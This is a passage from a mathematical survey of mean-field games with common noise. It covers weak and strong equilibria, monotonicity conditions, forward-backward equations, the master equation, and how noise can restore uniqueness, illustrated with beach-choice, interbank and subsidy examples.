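If everything is described by joint distributions, a player's lottery could be correlated with next month's common shock, and the player would then be acting on information it cannot have. Carmona and colleagues exclude this with a condition called compatibility, which requires a player's lottery to be independent of the future of B, W and μ, given what the player has observed so far. Limits do not automatically preserve compatibility. The proof restores it by letting μ be the joint distribution of the players' noise, actions and states, because the equilibrium condition for this enlarged μ implies compatibility.

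### What the extra randomness means for a player

The extra randomness can be a public coin toss. Suppose there is no noise and players want to gather at one of two meeting points, left or right. Everyone going to the same point is an equilibrium, whichever point it is. If all players follow the same public coin toss, the point where they gather is random. This is a weak equilibrium, which is why the solutions of Carmona and colleagues can be random even when σ₀ = 0.

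Their counterexample to the existence of strong equilibria is more surprising, because it does not depend on players having a choice between equilibria. In its simplest form, the state follows

dX = α dt + σ dW + σ₀(m) dB,

where m is the average state and the player's only reward is −α²/2. The best plan is to do nothing. Averaging over the players removes W and leaves

dm = σ₀(m) dB.

Martin Barlow constructed continuous functions σ₀, bounded and never close to zero, for which this equation has solutions but B does not determine any of them. For such a σ₀, the game has a weak equilibrium but no strong one.

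Tanaka's equation, an older example, works in a similar way to Barlow's functions and is easier to picture. Let σ₀(m) be +1 when m is zero or positive and −1 when m is negative. The jump at zero violates the theorem's continuity condition. A positive shock then pushes the average away from zero on either side, and a negative shock pushes it back toward zero. If the average starts at zero and some path m fits a given record of shocks, its mirror image −m fits the same record. The shocks therefore determine how far the average is from zero, but not on which side. Each time the average leaves zero, it is equally likely to go up or down.

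A player who records every shock in this game still cannot tell the sign of m. Its best estimate of m is zero, however large the true value is. The equivalence between noise-dependent and population-dependent policies, which holds in discrete time, therefore fails here, and a player may have to observe the population itself.

Bayraktar, He and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-field games with rough common noise: the compactification approach*, call the dependence on additional information a well-known drawback of weak equilibria. They argue that the common noise is the only source of uncertainty for the population, so it should determine the population. If the extra randomness comes from a public coin toss, a modeller can meet this objection by making the toss part of the common noise. Tanaka's example has no such missing event to add, because the equation itself does not determine the direction.

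### How crowd aversion makes an equilibrium strong

A condition introduced by Lasry and Lions excludes these problems in many games. Let F(x, μ) be the part of the reward that depends on the population. Lasry–Lions monotonicity requires that, for any two distributions μ and ν,

∫ [F(x, μ) − F(x, ν)] (μ − ν)(dx) ≤ 0.

When F is a cost, the inequality is reversed. The condition means that if the population shifts from ν to μ, rewards tend to fall in the places that gained players, relative to the places that lost them.

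Suppose there are two beaches, and a visitor's reward is minus the share of the population on the same beach. If the share on the first beach is p under μ and q under ν, the integral equals

(p − q)(−p + q) + (q − p)(−(1 − p) + (1 − q)) = −2(p − q)²,

which is never positive. The only equilibrium is an even split. If visitors like company instead, the sign flips, the condition fails, and there are three equilibria: everybody on the first beach, everybody on the second, and an even split.

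The renewable-energy model of Campi and Wu also satisfies the condition. A producer's reward depends on the population only through its revenue xP, so the integral equals the difference between two average capacities times the difference between the corresponding prices. More capacity never raises the price, so this product is never positive.

To prove uniqueness, Carmona and colleagues compare two equilibria, μ¹ and μ², that face the same common noise. Let J(i, j) be the expected reward of a player who uses the plan from equilibrium j while the population follows μⁱ. Each plan is a best response in its own equilibrium, so

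J(1, 1) ≥ J(1, 2) and J(2, 2) ≥ J(2, 1).

If best responses are unique and the equilibria differ, at least one of these inequalities is strict. Adding them and rearranging gives

[J(1, 1) − J(2, 1)] + [J(2, 2) − J(1, 2)] > 0.

Each bracket compares the same plan in two populations, so the player's private costs cancel. This leaves the expected value of the monotonicity integral for μ¹ and μ², summed over time, which cannot be positive. The two equilibria must therefore be the same.

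Besides crowd aversion, this argument requires that the population not affect how a player's state moves, because otherwise the same plan would lead to different states in the two populations. The reward must also split into a part that depends on the action and a part that depends on the population. Barlow's functions violate the requirement on motion because the average controls the strength of the common shock.

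The result is called pathwise uniqueness, meaning that two equilibria that face the same path of B must coincide. Toshio Yamada and Shinzo Watanabe showed that this kind of uniqueness makes weak solutions of ordinary stochastic differential equations strong. Carmona and colleagues extend the argument to games. If B does not determine μ in a weak equilibrium, a fixed path of B leaves a range of possible populations, each with some probability. Pathwise uniqueness implies that two populations drawn independently from this range always agree, which is possible only if the range contains a single population. B therefore determines μ, and the equilibrium is strong. In Tanaka's example, the averages of two such draws would be on opposite sides of zero half the time.

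### Marginal costs that run backwards

The other main route uses the stochastic maximum principle, which characterises a player's best plan through marginal costs. Ahuja (2014), in *Wellposedness of Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, applies it to games in which a player moves according to dX = α dt + σ dW + σ₀ dB and minimises

E[ ∫₀ᵀ α²/2 dt + g(X_T, μ_T) ].

Let Y_t be the expected increase in the final cost if the player's state rises by one small unit at time t. Moving a little faster at time t costs α at the margin and raises the final cost by Y_t, so the best action is α = −Y_t. In equilibrium, the state and the marginal cost satisfy

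dX = −Y dt + σ dW + σ₀ dB, with X₀ given,

dY = Z dW + Z₀ dB, with Y_T = ∂ₓg(X_T, Law(X_T | B)).

The equation for X runs forwards from a known initial value, while the equation for Y runs backwards from a terminal condition. Z and Z₀ describe how the player revises its forecast as it learns about the two noises. Without common noise, the terminal condition would contain the ordinary law of X_T instead of its conditional law given B.

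Ahuja proves that this system has a solution with Banach's fixed-point theorem. If a map always brings points closer together by at least some fixed proportion, repeated application leads to a single fixed point. No compactness is necessary. Over a short horizon, the map from the plan that everybody uses to a player's best response has this property, because a change in the others' behaviour has little time to affect the outcome. A long horizon has to be built up from short pieces, and the difficulty is to keep the pieces from becoming shorter and shorter. Ahuja overcomes it by requiring g to be convex in the player's own state and to satisfy a condition called weak monotonicity. For any two random variables ξ and ξ′,

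E[ (∂ₓg(ξ, Law(ξ)) − ∂ₓg(ξ′, Law(ξ′))) (ξ − ξ′) ] ≥ 0.

Weak monotonicity concerns players and the population moving together. If the whole population moves from ξ′ to ξ, the marginal cost of being further up must rise, on average, for those who moved up, which creates a force opposing the move. Lasry–Lions monotonicity instead compares the costs of different positions before and after the population shifts. For convex costs, the Lasry–Lions condition implies weak monotonicity, but the converse does not hold.

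The two conditions differ for the final cost (X_T − km_T)²/2, where m_T is the final average. Lasry–Lions monotonicity requires k ≤ 0, while weak monotonicity requires only k ≤ 1.

| k | What each player aims for | Lasry–Lions monotonicity | Weak monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | the mirror image of the average | holds | holds |
| 1 | the average | fails | holds |
| 2 | twice the average | fails | fails |

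The case k = 1 is a simple relative of the interbank lending model and has an explicit solution. As in the interbank model, the average moves only with the common shock, and each player uses the control α = (m_t − X_t)/(1 + T − t). A preference for being near the average therefore need not cause problems, as long as players don't want to go beyond it.

The case k = 2 is the game from the beginning of this section, which has no equilibrium when T = 1. Without common noise, the game has an equilibrium for every T ≠ 1. With T = 2, for example, a population that starts at 1 ends with an average of −1. Common noise rules out an equilibrium for every T ≥ 1, because when one unit of time remains, the players face the T = 1 game again, starting from the current average. That game has an equilibrium only if the average is exactly zero, and bringing it there despite random shocks would take infinite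 expected effort.

Neither existence theorem covers every case the other does. The theorem of Carmona and colleagues allows complicated dynamics and rewards but excludes many linear-quadratic games. Ahuja's theorem covers many of these games and gives a unique strong equilibrium, but it requires linear dynamics and convex costs.

Ahuja, Ren and Yang (2016), in *Forward-Backward Stochastic Differential Equations with Monotone Functionals and Mean Field Games*, extend this approach to a much larger class of equations. They start from a system that is easy to solve and transform it into the one they want in small steps, applying Banach's theorem at each step. They also prove that the optimal action has the form

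α_t = −𝒰(t, X_t, μ_t),

where 𝒰 is a non-random function. Under these assumptions, a population-dependent policy is therefore enough.

The maximum principle can describe equilibria in games where nobody has yet proved that one exists. *Mean field games with terminal state constraints* (Campi, Di Persio and Vardanyan, 2026) studies games in which every player must end in a prescribed convex set, as an investor might have to finish with a minimum level of wealth. Players can also choose how strongly the common noise affects them. Campi and colleagues treat the final state as the player's choice and run the state equation backwards from there, so the given starting point becomes a constraint. They derive forward-backward equations that characterise equilibria in a fairly general setting, but they prove existence only in a one-dimensional linear case without running costs.

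### When the shared shocks are small

If common noise is weak, a player might hope to get by with the solution of the game without it. Ahuja, Ren and Yang (2017), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Mean Field Games with Small Common Noise*, set the strength of the common noise to ε and expand the equilibrium action as

α^ε = α⁰ + εδ + terms smaller than ε.

The correction δ solves a linear system. As a function of the common noise it is Gaussian with mean zero, so to this order positive and negative shocks have equal and opposite effects.

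Under the corrected strategy, the player observes the current distribution at each moment and solves the game without common noise from there to the end. In the wind-power setting, a producer would draw up a timetable as if no more regional shocks were coming, and replace it whenever total capacity differed from what the timetable assumed. To first order, a player can ignore that others will also react to future shocks, but it still has to keep track of the population.

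Ahuja and colleagues prove that this strategy is an approximate Nash equilibrium of order ε². In these games, a player who ignores the population also loses only order ε², because its actions are wrong by order ε and the loss from an error near an optimum grows with the error's square. The order of the approximation alone is therefore not a strong reason to track the population. In the interbank model, with the parameters of the earlier example, a single bank that acts as if the average never moved loses about 0.38ρ². This more than doubled its cost at ρ = 0.5, but at ρ = 0.1 it adds only about 0.004, or 3%. A bank that tracks the average and replans loses nothing at any ρ. The advantage of replanning is that the actions themselves are right to first order. The expansion does not determine how small ε has to be in a particular game.

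### One path of shocks at a time

Most of the difficulties in this section come from conditioning on a random B. In 2026, two groups independently avoided this step by replacing B with one fixed path. The population then follows a non-random path of distributions, as in a game without common noise. The only remaining randomness comes from individual noise and any lotteries the players use.

However, the equation of motion now contains an integral against a single jagged path, and the usual theory of such integrals does not apply because it works with averages over many random paths. Rough path theory solves this by adding a second object that describes how the path's components move relative to one another over short intervals. Bayraktar and colleagues can then use relaxed controls and Kakutani's theorem without the finite table. They prove that an equilibrium exists for a given path when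 motion and costs are bounded and sufficiently regular and the set of actions is compact.

Friz and colleagues prove that their linear-quadratic version has a unique equilibrium. The average that players expect must match the true average, and their equilibrium condition also requires the two to have the same immediate response to the path. They let a player's state enter the common-noise term only linearly, because a shock can have either sign and a nonlinear dependence could destroy the convexity of the player's problem.

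Players in this version see the whole path of shocks at the start, so they prepare for a known sequence instead of acting under uncertainty about future shocks. This makes no difference in the interbank model if banks can see the current average, but it does in other games. In the case k = 0 of the earlier family, for example, a player wants to finish near zero. Suppose the player starts at zero, common noise of strength 1 is the only noise, and T = 1. A player who sees the shocks only as they arrive has an expected cost of (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.35. A player who knows B₁ in advance moves at the constant rate −B₁/2 and has a cost of B₁²/4, which averages 0.25, more than a quarter less.

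When Friz and colleagues draw the path from a Brownian motion, the player still has foresight because it minimises its expected cost given the entire path. Solving the game separately for every path and combining the solutions therefore does not produce an equilibrium of the ordinary game. Bayraktar and colleagues instead use the fixed-path games to describe which plans are admissible when B is random, which gives them a new characterisation of weak equilibria. Under additional structural assumptions, they prove that every weak equilibrium is strong, without first establishing pathwise uniqueness or assuming unique best responses.

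### From existence to a usable policy

An existence theorem does not give a player a usable strategy. Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point without providing a way to find it, and the proof by Carmona and colleagues selects a convergent subsequence without identifying it. Banach's theorem gives a procedure, which is to start from any guess and apply the map repeatedly, but each round requires the population's distribution under every possible history of shocks. The maximum principle gives the short rule α = −Y, but Y is a forecast that depends on the equilibrium the player is looking for.

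The best action is −𝒰(t, X_t, μ_t), but 𝒰 itself is still unknown. Ahuja and colleagues prove that it changes gradually with the state and the distribution, though they also describe a general model with common noise as "difficult and impractical to solve numerically or explicitly". One input of 𝒰 is an entire distribution, so nobody could tabulate it like a function of a few numbers. Under further conditions, 𝒰 satisfies a differential equation called the master equation.

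## Existence theorems from differential equations: the master equation

The function 𝒰 in the best action −𝒰(t, X_t, μ_t) is the slope of a player's expected remaining cost. Many existence proofs use differential equations to study that cost directly. Without common noise there are two such equations, and both can be solved by hand for a game with two beaches.

### A backward equation and a forward one

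Let p be the share of players on the first beach. At time T, each player pays a cost equal to the share of the population on its own beach. Before then a player can try to change beaches. It chooses a rate a, which gives it a probability of a·dt of switching in a short time dt, and pays a²/2 per unit of time. Let u₁ and u₂ be the expected remaining costs on the two beaches and z = u₁ − u₂ the gap between them. A player who leaves the first beach saves z, so its best rate is a = z if z is positive and zero otherwise. While the first beach is more crowded, nobody leaves the second, and

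dz/dt = z²/2, with z(T) = 2p(T) − 1,

dp/dt = −zp, with p(0) given.

The equation for z runs backwards from the end, because costs depend on what is still to come. The equation for p runs forwards from the start. Neither can be solved alone, since the final gap depends on the final crowd and the crowd moves according to the gap. With T = 1, the solution satisfies

p(0) = p(T)(p(T) + 1/2)².

If 72.6% of players start on the first beach, for example, 60% are there at the end.

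The same structure holds for players who move along a line according to dX = α dt + σ dW. Suppose they minimise the expected total of α²/2 + F(x, μ) plus a final cost G(x, μ). If u(t, x) is the expected remaining cost, the best action is α = −∂ₓu, since a player should move towards lower costs. The two equations are

−∂ₜu = ½σ² ∂ₓₓu − ½(∂ₓu)² + F(x, μ_t), with u(T, x) = G(x, μ_T),

∂ₜμ = ½σ² ∂ₓₓμ + ∂ₓ(μ ∂ₓu), with μ₀ given.

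The first is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, the standard equation for one player's optimal cost. The second is a Kolmogorov equation, which describes how the population drifts and spreads when every player acts optimally.

### What a shared shock does to the pair

*The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games* (Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues, 2015) adds a common noise σ₀ dB to every player's motion. This makes the population's path random, so a player's expected remaining cost u is also random.

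The final condition now causes a difficulty. At time T, u must equal G(x, μ_T), which depends on every shock up to T. Solving backwards along a single path of shocks would give a cost at time t that already reflects later shocks, and no player can know those. An extra unknown v solves this problem:

du = [−½(σ² + σ₀²) ∂ₓₓu + ½(∂ₓu)² − F(x, μ) − σ₀² ∂ₓv] dt + σ₀ v dB,

dμ = [½(σ² + σ₀²) ∂ₓₓμ + ∂ₓ(μ ∂ₓu)] dt − σ₀ ∂ₓμ dB.

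The term σ₀ v dB revises the forecast when a shock arrives. If a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether a position costs 1 or 3, its expected cost today is 2, and the toss moves that expectation up or down by 1. These revisions average to zero, so their running total is a martingale. The term with ∂ₓv appears because the same shock both moves the player and changes the forecast.

The system now has three unknown random functions. Cardaliaguet and colleagues simplify it by measuring positions relative to the accumulated common shock. In these coordinates, the population no longer receives a random push, but F and G become random because they generally change under such a shift. They don't change in Lacker and Webster's games, which is why those games stay solvable. Cardaliaguet and colleagues use a step-by-step method like that of Ahuja, Ren and Yang to prove that the transformed system has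 exactly one solution. Schauder's theorem doesn't help here, for the same reason as in the probabilistic proofs.

Without common noise, the population's path is deterministic, so its effect on a player can be treated as a dependence on time. Kolokoltsov and Troeva point out that this is generally impossible when the path is random. They describe the limit as a game between one tagged player and a second "player" whose state is the whole distribution. This suggests looking for the expected cost as a function U(t, x, μ) of time, the player's state and the current distribution. U is not random, because all the randomness enters through its arguments. Finding an equation for U requires differentiating with respect to μ.

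### Differentiating with respect to a population

On the two beaches the distribution is a single number p, so a function of the distribution is an ordinary function f(p). Take a small fraction s of the population, drawn evenly from both beaches, and put it on the first. The share there becomes (1 − s)p + s, so f changes by about s(1 − p)f′(p). Putting the same fraction on the second beach changes f by about −s·p·f′(p). The derivative of f with respect to the distribution therefore has two values, one for each beach:

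(1 − p)f′(p) and −p f′(p).

For f(p) = p² and p = 0.3, the two values are 0.42 and −0.18. Their average over the population is zero, and their difference is f′(p), the effect of moving players from the second beach to the first.

On a line, the derivative has a value for every position y. It is the function δU/δμ(μ, y) for which

lim (1/s)[U((1 − s)μ + sν) − U(μ)] = ∫ δU/δμ(μ, y) (ν − μ)(dy)

as s goes to zero, for every distribution ν. It measures the effect of adding players at y. Its slope in y,

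D_μU(μ, y) = ∂_y δU/δμ(μ, y),

measures the effect of pushing the players at y slightly to the right.

| Function of the distribution | Adding players at y | Pushing the players at y |
|---|---|---|
| average m | y − m | 1 |
| variance V | (y − m)² − V | 2(y − m) |

Pushing players who are already above the average raises the variance, for instance, and pushing those below lowers it.

These derivatives also show why common noise has such a strong effect on the equation for U. With N players, U is a function of N positions, and its second derivative with respect to the positions of two different players is D²_μμU/N², where D²_μμU is the second derivative with respect to the distribution. Individual noises are independent, so they involve only the N terms in which a player is paired with itself. The D²_μμU parts of those terms add up to order 1/N, which vanishes as N grows. Common noise moves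 all players together, so it involves all N² pairs, and their total contribution remains however large N is.

### The master equation

For the two beaches without common noise, let Z(t, p) be the gap in costs when the current share is p. As long as p is above one half, the chain rule gives

∂ₜZ − pZ ∂ₚZ − Z²/2 = 0, with Z(T, p) = 2p − 1.

This single equation replaces the forward and backward pair. Solving the pair from many starting points produces its solution, since each solution gives the value of Z at one starting point. With one unit of time left:

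| Share on the first beach now | Rate at which its players leave | Share there at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 61% | 0.10 | 55% |
| 73% | 0.18 | 60% |
| 86% | 0.26 | 65% |
| 100% | 0.33 | 70% |

The middle column is a population-dependent policy. It applies to any starting distribution, so it is a master policy.

For players on a line with common noise, the master equation is

∂ₜU + ½(σ² + σ₀²) ∂ₓₓU − ½(∂ₓU)² + F(x, μ)

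+ ∫ [½(σ² + σ₀²) ∂_y D_μU(t, x, μ, y) − D_μU(t, x, μ, y) ∂ₓU(t, y, μ)] μ(dy)

+ σ₀² ∫ ∂ₓD_μU(t, x, μ, y) μ(dy) + ½σ₀² ∬ D²_μμU(t, x, μ, y, y′) μ(dy) μ(dy′) = 0,

with U(T, x, μ) = G(x, μ).

The first line is the usual equation for one player facing a population that stands still. The second line accounts for the predictable movement of the population, as players at y drift at their own best rate −∂ₓU(t, y, μ) and spread out. Both terms in the third line come from common noise. The first arises because a shock moves the player and the population together, and the second because the population's position is uncertain.

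The games from the previous section with final cost (X_T − km_T)²/2 and no running cost except α²/2 have an explicit solution. Write s = T − t for the time left and m for the current average. Then

U(t, x, μ) = (x − K)²/(2(1 + s)) + c(t), where K = km/(1 + (1 − k)s).

K is the player's forecast of its target km_T, and c(t) is the cost that future noise adds. The best action is (K − x)/(1 + s).

When k = 1, players want to end near the average, and K equals m. In units of σ₀²/(2(1 + s)), common noise then contributes +1 through the player's own position, −2 through the joint movement of player and crowd, and +1 through the crowd's position. These terms sum to zero because a shock that moves everyone equally leaves distances unchanged. Without its third line, the master equation would include a risk that the players do not face.

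In this family of games, common noise affects only c(t), so the policy is the same function of x and μ as without the noise. In general, the additional terms depend on x and also change the policy.

The solution U also identifies the unknown v in the stochastic pair. Cardaliaguet and colleagues show that

v_t(x) = ∫ D_μU(t, x, μ_t, y) μ_t(dy),

which is the change in a player's expected cost when the whole population shifts slightly while the player stays at x.

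### When the state and the population are enough

Once U is known, the equilibrium policy is α = −∂ₓU(t, x, μ), and other costs of moving give a corresponding formula. Gangbo, Mészáros and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mean Field Games Master Equations with Non-separable Hamiltonians and Displacement Monotonicity* that a sufficiently smooth U with bounded derivatives guarantees a unique equilibrium of this form. A player who observes the population can then act optimally without knowing the history of shocks.

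As in discrete time, however, the policy also needs the current value of any shock that persists, such as productivity. Bertucci and Meynard (2024), in *A Study of Common Noise in Mean Field Games*, represent such a shock by a process θ that every player observes and that enters the costs and the motion of the players:

dθ = −b(θ, μ) dt + σ_θ dB.

The expected cost becomes U(t, x, θ, μ), and the master equation gains ordinary first and second derivatives in θ. If the noise in θ is the only common noise, the equation has no second derivatives in μ, because a shock to θ does not immediately move the players.

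Bertucci and Meynard also let the population influence θ. θ then lies between neutral common noise and a major player, because it responds to the players but does not optimize an objective. If b depends only on θ, the existing theory needs little change. If b also depends on the population, the equation can break down in finite time unless further monotonicity conditions hold.

A simple subsidy model shows why. Each producer adds capacity at rate α, pays α²/2 per unit of time, and receives a subsidy θ_T on each unit it owns at the end. The subsidy follows dθ = cm dt + σ_θ dB, where m is average capacity. A producer's best rate is its forecast of θ_T. If A is this forecast and s the time left, average capacity grows at the expected rate A, so

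A = θ + c(ms + As²/2), which gives A = (θ + cms)/(1 − cs²/2).

Suppose θ = 1, m = 0.5 and half a unit of time remains. If the subsidy does not depend on capacity (c = 0), producers build at rate 1. If it falls as capacity grows (c = −2), they build at rate 0.4. If it rises with capacity (c = 2), they build at rate 2, because each expects the others' building to raise the subsidy. Here the formula breaks down when one unit of time remains, since expected building and the expected subsidy then raise each other without limit. A producer's payment does not depend on the others directly, so the feedback comes entirely from the government's response.

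### How the equation breaks down

A master equation with smooth data has a solution over a short enough time horizon, even without monotonicity. Over longer horizons, two problems can arise.

The equilibrium may stop being unique. Suppose the players on the two beaches like company, so that the final cost is minus the share of the population on the same beach. If the population starts evenly split and at most one unit of time remains, the only equilibrium is for everybody to stay put. With two units left, there are three equilibria, in which the split stays even, 81% of players end up on the first beach, or 81% end up on the second. The initial gap between u₁ and u₂ is 0, −0.38 and +0.38 respectively, so no single function U can return all three values.

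U can also become infinitely sensitive to the population. In the games with target km_T, a small increase in the average changes the slope ∂ₓU at the rate

−k/[(1 + s)(1 + (1 − k)s)].

For k = 1, the size of this number never exceeds 1. For k = 2, the game that had no equilibrium over one unit of time, it is 2.7 with half a unit of time left and 10.5 with 0.9 units left, and it grows without bound as s approaches 1.

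Monotonicity prevents both problems. Cardaliaguet and colleagues prove that, for a horizon of any length, the master equation with common noise has exactly one classical solution, one for which all the derivatives in the equation exist and are continuous. They assume that:

- players live on a circle, or its counterpart in higher dimensions, which avoids questions about boundaries;
- every player has individual noise, and a common shock moves everyone by the same amount;
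- the cost of acting does not depend on the population, and it makes very fast movement so expensive that optimal speeds stay bounded;
- F and G satisfy Lasry–Lions monotonicity, so players prefer to avoid crowds;
- F and G are differentiable several times in x and twice in μ, with bounded derivatives.

The last condition excludes a cost equal to the density of players at a point, because a tiny change in their positions can change this density enormously. A cost based on the average density over a small neighbourhood is a suitable alternative.

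The proof reverses the earlier argument. It starts the stochastic pair from a distribution μ₀ at time t₀ and defines U(t₀, x, μ₀) as u at time t₀, which is not random because no shock has arrived yet. Showing that U is smooth is the hard part. Cardaliaguet and colleagues differentiate the pair with respect to μ₀, which gives a linear system for the effect of a small change in the starting population. They then use monotonicity to bound that effect. The smoothness of U later helps connect the limit to games with finitely many players. Macroeconomists had already worked with related equations for aggregate shocks.

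### Two kinds of monotonicity

Gangbo and colleagues obtain a solution under a different condition, displacement monotonicity, which is essentially the weak monotonicity that Ahuja used. Three examples of final costs show that it neither implies nor follows from Lasry–Lions monotonicity.

| Final cost of a player at x | What the player wants | Lasry–Lions monotonicity | Displacement monotonicity |
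|---|---|---|---|
| (x² − 1)² | to be at −1 or 1, wherever the others are | holds | fails |
| average of exp(−(x − y)²) over the others' positions y | to be far from others | holds | fails |
| average of √(1 + (x − y)²) over the others' positions y | to be close to others | fails | holds |

The third cost fails the Lasry–Lions condition, which requires the monotonicity integral for a cost to be nonnegative. When one population is gathered at 0 and the other at 1, the integral is 2 − 2√2 ≈ −0.83.

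The other two costs fail displacement monotonicity because they are not convex in the player's own position, which Gangbo and colleagues show the condition requires. A bounded cost on the whole line can be convex only if it is constant, so an aversion to crowds that fades with distance, as in the second row, always violates the condition. The condition holds if players also have a strong enough preference for staying near a home position. For the second cost, adding 2x² is enough.

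Gangbo and colleagues build their solution in short steps, working backwards from T. Each step uses the solution from the previous one as a new final cost. The length of a step depends on how sensitive that cost is to the population. In the game with k = 2, the sensitivity grows so quickly that the steps could never add up to one unit of time. Under displacement monotonicity, U inherits the condition at every earlier time, and this bounds its sensitivity. The steps can then all have the same length, so finitely many of them cover any horizon. (The theorem requires costs with bounded slopes, so it does not literally cover the quadratic examples, but their formulas show the same mechanism.)

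Their theorem also allows the cost of moving to depend on the crowd, as it does for a driver in traffic. To their knowledge, it was the first to cover such games for horizons of any length. *The Global Well-posedness for Master Equations of Mean Field Games of Controls* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which players also respond to each other's actions, as traders do when other people's trades move the price. It proves that the master equation has a unique solution under either form of monotonicity, each stated for the cost of the whole game.

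Existence results under Lasry–Lions monotonicity depend more on individual noise than those under displacement monotonicity. Without any noise, the cost (x² − 1)² gives a player at 0 two equally good destinations when more than a quarter of a unit of time remains. The player's expected cost then has a kink at 0, so there is no classical solution even though Lasry–Lions monotonicity holds. *Global Well-Posedness of Displacement Monotone Degenerate Mean Field Games Master Equations* (Bansil, Mészáros and Mou, 2023) shows that displacement monotonicity is enough when players have no individual noise, with or without common noise. The convexity it requires rules out such ties.

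Neither of these standard conditions is necessary for a well-behaved master equation. *Mean Field Game Master Equations with Anti-monotonicity Conditions* (2022) shows that solutions exist with common noise under a third kind of condition, and *Linear-quadratic extended mean field games with common noises* (2023) uses another for a class of linear-quadratic games.

### Finitely many states and sudden common shocks

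If players have finitely many states and common shocks arrive only at known dates, one can avoid the master equation. Between shocks, the population as a whole evolves deterministically, so the original forward and backward pair applies, and both equations are ordinary differential equations. One then joins the solutions at the shock dates.

Suppose the two-beach game, with players who avoid crowds, lasts two units of time. Halfway through, a storm strikes with probability 1/2 and drives everyone to the second beach. There are three pieces to solve: before the storm date, after a storm, and after no storm. Just before that date, a player's expected cost is the average over the two outcomes:

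u₁ = ½ u₁(no storm) + ½ u₂(storm),

u₂ = ½ u₂(no storm) + ½ u₂(storm).

The storm sends both kinds of player to the same place, so its contribution cancels in the gap u₁ − u₂. Just before the storm date, the gap is half what it would be without the risk. Players therefore have less reason to move early, since a storm might make the effort pointless. If 79.3% start on the first beach, 72.6% are still there at the storm date, compared with 68.4% without the risk of a storm.

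Afterwards, a player on the second beach should stay if there was no storm, because the first beach is more crowded. If there was a storm, the player should leave at a rate that starts at 0.33. The time and the player's own position are the same in both cases, so no population-independent policy can be right in both. The player could choose correctly by observing either the current share p or a record of the storm.

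The method also works when the probability of a shock depends on the distribution just before it, as when crowding makes a disease outbreak more likely. But like noise-dependent policies, it needs more pieces as the number of possible shock histories grows, and its solution holds for only one starting distribution. A master equation for the same game needs no branches for different histories, but it must be solved for every possible p.

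### What the equation gives and what it requires

The probabilistic existence theorems mostly give a random path of distributions and a best plan along that path. A classical solution U gives the policy for every time, state and distribution, so the policy still applies if the population strays from its expected path. Under the theorem of Gangbo and colleagues, the policy also changes at most in proportion to a change in the distribution, so a small error in measuring the population causes only a small error in a player's move. The equilibrium is also strong, because the policy and the common noise together determine how the population moves.

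Despite these advantages, the master-equation approach is less general than the theorem of Carmona and colleagues. Their theorem covers games with several equilibria, such as those in which players prefer to be near one another, whereas a master equation describes the value of a game only if its equilibrium is unique. Their theorem also lets the strength of the common noise depend on the population. The main master-equation theorems assume a constant strength, so they do not apply to Barlow's example, where the shocks do not determine the average.

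Bertucci and Meynard relax some of the smoothness requirements by using "Lipschitz solutions", for which ∂ₓU may have kinks as long as its rate of change stays bounded. The costs then need not be differentiable in μ, but the proofs for long horizons still use one of the two forms of monotonicity.

Computing U is a separate problem. With two beaches, U at each beach is a function of time and one number, which a computer can tabulate easily. With ten states and every share rounded to the nearest percent, there are about 4.3 trillion possible distributions. For players on a line, describing μ takes infinitely many numbers, so a computer can only approximate U or track a few features of the population.

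## Uniqueness theorems: how a shared shock can leave a single equilibrium

Monotonicity guarantees a unique equilibrium, but many games are not monotone because players want to be where the others are. In some of these games, common noise can make the equilibrium unique.

The idea comes from ordinary differential equations. The equation

dx/dt = sign(x)√|x|, with x(0) = 0,

has infinitely many solutions. One stays at zero forever, and others wait there for any length of time before leaving to the right or the left. With a little noise, the equation becomes

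dx = sign(x)√|x| dt + ε dB,

which has exactly one solution for each path of B. The noise knocks x off zero at once, and the equation then carries it further away. As ε shrinks, the solution approaches t²/4 or −t²/4, each with probability 1/2, and the solutions that wait at zero drop out. Delarue (2018), in *Restoring Uniqueness to Mean-Field Games by Randomizing the Equilibria*, traces this use of noise back to work by Zvonkin on stochastic differential equations and carries it over to games.

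### A crowd between two towns

Suppose players start at 0, halfway between towns at −1 and +1, and have one unit of time. Each moves according to dX = α dt + σ dW + σ₀ dB and minimises the expected value of

∫₀¹ α²/2 dt + (X₁ − τ(m₁))²/2,

where m₁ is the final average position and τ(m₁) is where players would like to finish. Let τ(m) be 4m when m lies between −1/4 and 1/4, and otherwise +1 or −1, whichever has the same sign as m. Players then want to be in the town towards which the crowd leans, or somewhere in between if it hardly leans at all.

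This game is a simplified version of the one in Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom's *Selection of Equilibria in a Linear Quadratic Mean-Field Game* (2018). Their version also penalises players for being away from zero during the game, which changes the formulas but not the argument.

Let A be the players' forecast of τ(m₁) and s = 1 − t the time left. A player's best action is (A − X)/(1 + s), and averaging over the players gives the equation for the mean:

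dm = (A − m)/(1 + s) dt + σ₀ dB.

Without common noise, the forecast never changes and the average finishes at A/2. The forecast is correct only if A = τ(A/2), which has the solutions −1, 0 and 1. The game therefore has three equilibria, in which the average finishes at −1/2, 0 or 1/2.

Foguen Tchuendom proved that common noise of any strength leaves only one equilibrium in linear-quadratic games where the average enters through bounded functions that change at a limited rate. The bound is important because common noise left no equilibrium in the earlier game, where players aimed for the unbounded target 2m.

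### Why the other equilibria disappear

Working backwards from the end of the game shows why. When less than 1/3 of a unit of time remains, the game has a single equilibrium from any current average, even without common noise, because players acting on an expectation no longer have time to move the crowd far enough to make it come true. If the crowd is well to the right by then, everybody heads right.

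Without common noise, a crowd that heads left from the start never reaches a position from which everybody would have to head right, so players can keep believing that everybody will go left. Common noise can move the crowd to any position, so players' forecast a little earlier is an average over what would happen at each one. This averaging limits how sharply the forecast can depend on the crowd's current position. The equilibrium is then unique over another short step back in time, and repeating the argument extends uniqueness back to the start.

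The forecast satisfies a small version of the master equation. Let x = m/(1 + s), which is where the average would be expected to finish if everybody aimed for zero. Then

∂ₜA + (A ∂ₓA + ½σ₀² ∂ₓₓA)/(1 + s)² = 0, with A = τ(x) at the end.

Apart from the factor (1 + s)², this is Burgers' equation, a standard model in fluid dynamics. Without the σ₀² term its solutions can develop jumps. The σ₀² term acts like the viscosity of a fluid and turns each jump into a steep but smooth slope. When σ₀ is small, the forecast at the start of this game is very close to

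A = tanh(x/σ₀²),

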